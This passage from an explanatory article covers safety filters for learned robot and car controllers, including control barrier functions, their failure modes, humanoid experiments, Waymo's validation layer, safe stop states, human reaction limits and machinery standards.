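Because the condition is linear in u, a computer can solve this very quickly. Write the condition as a·u ≥ c, where a collects the terms that multiply u and c = −αh − ∇h·f. If the policy's action already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise the answer is

u = u_policy + a(c − a·u_policy)/‖a‖².

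Suppose the robot's velocity follows its commands directly and α is 1 per second. Moving towards the wall at speed v gives ḣ = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ h. Two metres from the wall, h is 1.5 and the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. One metre away, it may approach at only 0.5. If the policy there commands 1.2 metres per second towards the wall and 0.8 along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

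This can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose its destination is behind a long wall and the policy always steers straight towards that destination. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly across from its destination and stops there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns such unwanted resting points. They do not violate the safety condition, but whether it is safe to stand still depends on where the robot is.

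### What the guarantee assumes

Ames and colleagues state a theorem that makes no assumption about how good the policy is, so the policy could even issue random commands. A plant that starts in the safe set stays there if every state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition, h has a nonzero slope at the boundary, and the filtered controller responds smoothly enough to changes in the state. But the theorem applies only to the plant that the equations describe, and a real machine can differ from that plant in four ways.

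- The model can be wrong. If the floor is more slippery than f and g imply, the robot slides on after the filter has told it to stop.
- The state estimate can be wrong or old. If a camera places the wall 20 centimetres too far away, the filter lets the robot come 20 centimetres too close.
- The actuators can be too weak. If the condition demands more force than the motors have, no available action satisfies it and the filter has no solution. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore requires a fallback for when the optimisation fails.
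- Something can push the machine. If disturbances reduce ḣ by at most δ, then h can sink to −δ/α. With α at 1 per second, a steady drift of 0.1 metres per second lets the robot intrude 10 centimetres. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the plant still remains in a slightly enlarged set.

Designers can add a margin to h to allow for errors of known size, but not for errors they haven't anticipated.

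The safe set can also go out of date. If someone leaves a pallet where the floor used to be clear, a proof that the robot avoids the walls no longer covers everything it could hit. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repairs such a proof only around the new obstacle and adjusts the policy there if necessary. The method succeeded with all five new obstacles across four benchmarks and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch mostly failed. An inspection robot in a mine can wait that long, but a car on a road has to rely on a filter that takes in new obstacles as its sensors detect them.

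### Braking on a wet road

For a car, h cannot simply be the distance to the obstacle. The brakes change the car's speed, and only then does the speed change the distance, so ḣ = −v contains no command for the filter to adjust. Ames and colleagues describe a solution: pick an emergency manoeuvre and let h be the smallest clearance the car would have if it began the manoeuvre now. If the manoeuvre is braking at b metres per second squared after a delay of τ seconds, and the obstacle is d metres away, then

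h = d − vτ − v²/(2b).

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, with b = 6 and τ = 0.5, needs

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

to stop. The filter can deal with the delay by working from the position the car will have reached when the brakes respond. From there ḣ = −v + vu/b, where u is the braking, so the condition requires

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v).

With α at 0.5 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 4 metres per second squared when there are 10 metres to spare, and the full 6 when there are none. Passengers therefore feel the braking build up, whereas a Simplex monitor that waited until the last moment would apply it all at once.

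Now suppose rain halves the available braking to 3 metres per second squared. The car needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres to stop. The filter's only error is its outdated value of b, but this makes it calculate a positive h at any distance between 26.25 and 45 metres, when a crash is already unavoidable. If a stationary car comes into view 26.25 metres ahead, the filter brakes as hard as it can, but the moving car still hits the stationary one at about 10.6 metres per second, with half its original kinetic energy.

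A designer could assume wet roads all year. At 26.25 metres from an obstacle, the filter would then allow at most 11.1 metres per second, even on a dry road. The car could instead estimate how slippery the road is, which would allow higher speeds on dry roads but add another estimate that can be wrong.

The policy may also fail in rain if it learned to drive on dry roads. Suppose it gets into a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the filter fails to prevent a crash in one of every 1,000 such situations. If the two failures are independent, a crash happens once in a million hours. But if one in 20 of the dangerous situations arises on a wet road, where the filter also fails because its value of b is wrong, a crash happens about every 20,000 hours, or fifty times as often.

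### Two humanoids with barrier functions

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy with a safety filter, then removed the filter. They argue that a humanoid's state estimates are too noisy and its computing time too short for a filter to work well on the robot. During simulated training, the filter corrected unsafe commands, and the reward function penalized the policy for each correction. They hoped the policy would learn to propose safe actions unaided.

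They tested the parts of the method separately on a simpler task, in which a simulated agent crosses a flat world full of obstacles. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 random worlds.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
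| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter but without the penalty came to depend on the filter, and with the filter off it did worse than a policy trained without one. The penalty explains most of the success in the right-hand column, since the combined method's 92.7 percent and the penalty-only policy's 91.9 percent are too close to tell apart in 1,000 tests. The combined method had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, succeeding in 91.7 percent of tests against 87.6 percent for the penalty alone. Even for the best policy, switching the filter off raised the failure rate from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

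On a real Unitree G1, the policy acted fifty times a second with no filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without seeing them. With a policy trained without the method, it caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations of skill are convincing, but the researchers do not report how often the real robot failed. Without the filter, the theorem's safety guarantee no longer applies, so the robot's safety depends on what the network learned.

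Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, took the opposite approach and kept the filter on the robot. Their filter is added to a finished policy and keeps joint positions, joint speeds, torques and the distances between body parts within limits. They tested it on a Kinova robot arm by starting the policy from an unfamiliar pose. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and the arm shut itself down, while the filtered policy stayed within all its limits.

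A Unitree H1 humanoid was harder to keep within its limits. In runs of about a minute, the filter cut violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. Nearly all the improvement came from torque limits, where violations fell from 8.97 per second to none. Violations of joint speed limits fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and with a second version of the filter they rose to 1.32. In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation. One likely reason for the difference is that the model was inaccurate, since the robot's real mass differed from the official description by more than 8 kilograms. The researchers corrected most of this and had the filter estimate the unexplained forces, but some error remained.

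They also stress-tested the policy in simulation by commanding a high speed, ending each run when the robot fell, broke a limit or ran out of time. The policy alone broke a joint limit in 84 percent of runs and collided with itself in the other 16 percent, and clamping its torques made no difference. With the filter, no run broke a limit, and the median run lasted about 3 seconds instead of 2.6. But every run ended in a fall because none of the filter's limits concerned balance, so the filter protected the robot's joints but did little to protect anyone standing next to it.

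On uneven ground, the limits sometimes conflicted, leaving the filter with no solution. The researchers tried two fallbacks, either damping the joints or returning to the policy with clamped torques. Neither clearly kept the robot up longer than the other, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover either one.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a related idea at a much larger scale. The company says a separate onboard validation layer checks the paths its Driver proposes against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explains why the company did not settle for an end-to-end system, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering. He said such systems could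 not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation, and that a car on the road has no equivalent of reloading the page. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end designs.

The layer differs from a classic Simplex monitor, which engineers keep simple enough to verify. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. This may let it handle situations that a short formula cannot, but Waymo then has to test the layer in much the same way as the policy it checks.

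It is also unclear how independent the checker is. In its earlier description, Waymo says that the same foundation model predicts what other road users will do, generates paths for the car and produces signals for validating those paths. If that model fails to recognise a lorry, the proposed path and the check could both be wrong. Waymo uses lidar, radar and cameras to make this less likely. In its two accounts, Waymo does not say how often the layer rejects a path, how often it rejects a good one or how often it passes a bad one. An outsider would need those figures to judge the layer.

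### What a barrier function cannot express

A barrier function has to be a formula over quantities the machine can measure or estimate. Distance, speed and temperature are easy to include, but a lane closure marked by a row of traffic cones is much harder. If the cones stand 10 metres apart across the lane, a car 2 metres wide can pass between them with 4 metres to spare on each side, so any function based on clearance stays well above zero as the car enters the closed lane. The Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes did not hit anything.

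Designers could add a variable for whether the lane is closed and define h as the distance to the closed area. The filter would then work, provided the perception system sets the variable correctly from the cones, the signs and a parked work truck. That is the difficult part, and the theorem does not cover it. A police officer's raised hand is even harder to interpret, because it can mean "stop" to one driver and "wait, then go" to another, and it overrides a green light.

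Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes beside it are physically clear, but the car should still turn around or take another route. To recognise such situations, Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network that combines images with text, which passes hints to the driving system. Waymo considers these models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so the component best able to interpret the scene cannot control the car from moment to moment.

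A filter can still save lives even if it cannot interpret a police officer's directions. Suppose 70 of every 100 serious failures are physical, such as following too closely, and a filter prevents 90 percent of those. That leaves 37 failures, and engineers can concentrate on the kinds the filter misses. A collision filter may even help after the car misinterprets a situation, since a car that wrongly enters a closed lane can still brake for a worker it detects there.

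This reply is right about the value of filters, but the two kinds of failure are not fully separate. At 30 metres per second on a dry road, the car in the braking example needs 90 metres to stop. If a worker steps out from behind a truck 40 metres ahead, no filter can prevent the collision. To avoid it, the car must already have slowed down because it recognised that people might be working there.

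### Where is a machine safe?

Every fallback needs a safe state, which is a condition that the machine can enter and hold without causing harm. For many machines this means standing still with the power off, which is why factories have emergency-stop buttons. But cutting the power to other machines is one of the more dangerous things an operator can do.

| Machine | If someone cuts the power | A better safe state | What it takes to get there |
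|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with brakes | It stops and holds its position | The same | Working brakes |
| Balancing humanoid | It falls | Kneeling or sitting | Working legs and a second or more |
| Tokamak | The plasma escapes control and can strain the machine | No plasma, after a gradual reduction in current | Working coils and controllers throughout |
| Driverless car on a freeway | It stops in traffic | Parked off the road | Working sensors, steering and brakes, and somewhere to park |
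| Aeroplane in flight | It loses thrust and perhaps control | A holding circle, then a landing | Nearly everything |

Hobbs and colleagues give holding circles and stable spacecraft orbits as examples of safe sets for vehicles that cannot stop. Neither lasts forever, because fuel runs out, but both give people time to decide what to do.

Except for the arm, the machines in the table need continuous control until they reach a safe state, possibly while the fault that made them stop is still present. Reaching that state can also be the hardest part of the task. In the EXL-50U tokamak experiment, the learned policy controlled the plasma well until the operators began to reduce the plasma current, when the oscillations grew. A policy that works well in normal operation may therefore be the wrong controller for shutting down.

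A car can reach a state that is safe for itself but dangerous for others. Waymo (2020) uses the industry's term "minimal risk condition" for the safe stop its cars fall back to. On a quiet street, stopping at the kerb is usually enough. On a freeway, a driver approaching a stopped car at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the braking, the driver needs 195 metres. If the stopped car is just beyond a bend, its passengers might have been safer if it had continued slowly to the next exit.

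Electrical safety standards for machinery define three categories of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts power immediately, a Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest and then cuts power, and a Category 2 stop leaves the power on. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility gave its humanoid Digit a Category 1 stop. A Category 1 stop helps a two-legged robot only if it comes to rest in a pose it can hold without power. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases nearly 500 joules if it collapses, several thousand times the energy of the slow arm in the cage.

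Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people on 15 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the safe state, because a kneeling robot has less far to fall and probably no longer needs to balance.

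Suppose the robot takes two seconds to kneel and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that designers of machine guards commonly assume. The robot must notice the person at least 3.2 metres before they come within reach. If the person appears from around a corner two metres away, they arrive after 1.25 seconds, while the robot is still moving. Safety therefore depends on the building's layout, and a robot that is safe in an open warehouse may not be safe in a narrow corridor.

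### How quickly a person can step in

Operators often name a human supervisor as the last safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the supervisor acted correctly but could not recover the aircraft. An F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed orders to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the dive's average speed, about four seconds passed between the first call and the third. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the student's aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

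The system, called Auto GCAS, is a fallback controller with a pilot in place of the policy. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions, because pilots could switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. To find out how long the system could wait, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that pilots would not find a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Because the system waits until an attentive pilot would already have acted, it cannot ask a person for permission first.

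People who supervise learned policies also have very little time to intervene. A humanoid's uncorrected lean grows about 27-fold in one second, so a one-degree lean becomes unrecoverable before anyone can reach a button. A car at 54 km/h travels 15 metres in that second. Supervisors must also judge whether the policy is about to correct itself, and the longer they wait, the less time they have to act. After hundreds of uneventful hours, they may not be watching closely.

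People are far more useful when the plant changes slowly or when someone has to interpret a situation. ENEOS's operators had plenty of time to reject a bad recommendation. A remote assistant can look at a picture of a closed lane and tell a stationary car what to do. The assistant can still be wrong, as the school-bus incident in Austin showed, but the car can wait for the answer. This suggests having an automatic filter enforce the physical limits that need a fast response and leaving slower judgements to people, with a safe place for the machine to wait while they decide.

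### Standards and machinery law

ISO published a revised edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other its installation in a workplace, and the new edition includes earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. The standard suits arms that stay in place when they stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reported that no equivalent existed for mobile robots that must balance. Automation World describes Agility's proposal for a standard covering what the company calls "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators". ISO began developing a standard on the subject, ISO 25785-1, which was still a working draft in 2025.

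In the meantime, manufacturers apply the standards that exist. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* lists ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 among the standards the company built Digit to meet, and says that a recognised US testing laboratory approved the robot on a customer's production line. ISO 13849 grades the reliability of safety functions. Digit's safety controller supports functions at level d, which corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. The grade covers whether the stop function works when triggered, but not whether stopping is safe for a two-legged robot or how often the walking policy will make a stop necessary.

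A new EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. Under it, the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not take the machines beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions. If a similar rule had applied in Xiangyang, such records might have shown who or what started the kick.

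The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety function conventional. A factory robot with a learned policy could avoid that assessment if its safety filter were simple and fixed, but not if the filter were a learning system. Driverless cars fall under separate vehicle law, so the requirement would not affect Waymo's AI-based layer. The regulation's wording leaves room for argument about whether a learned policy with frozen weights counts as self-evolving.
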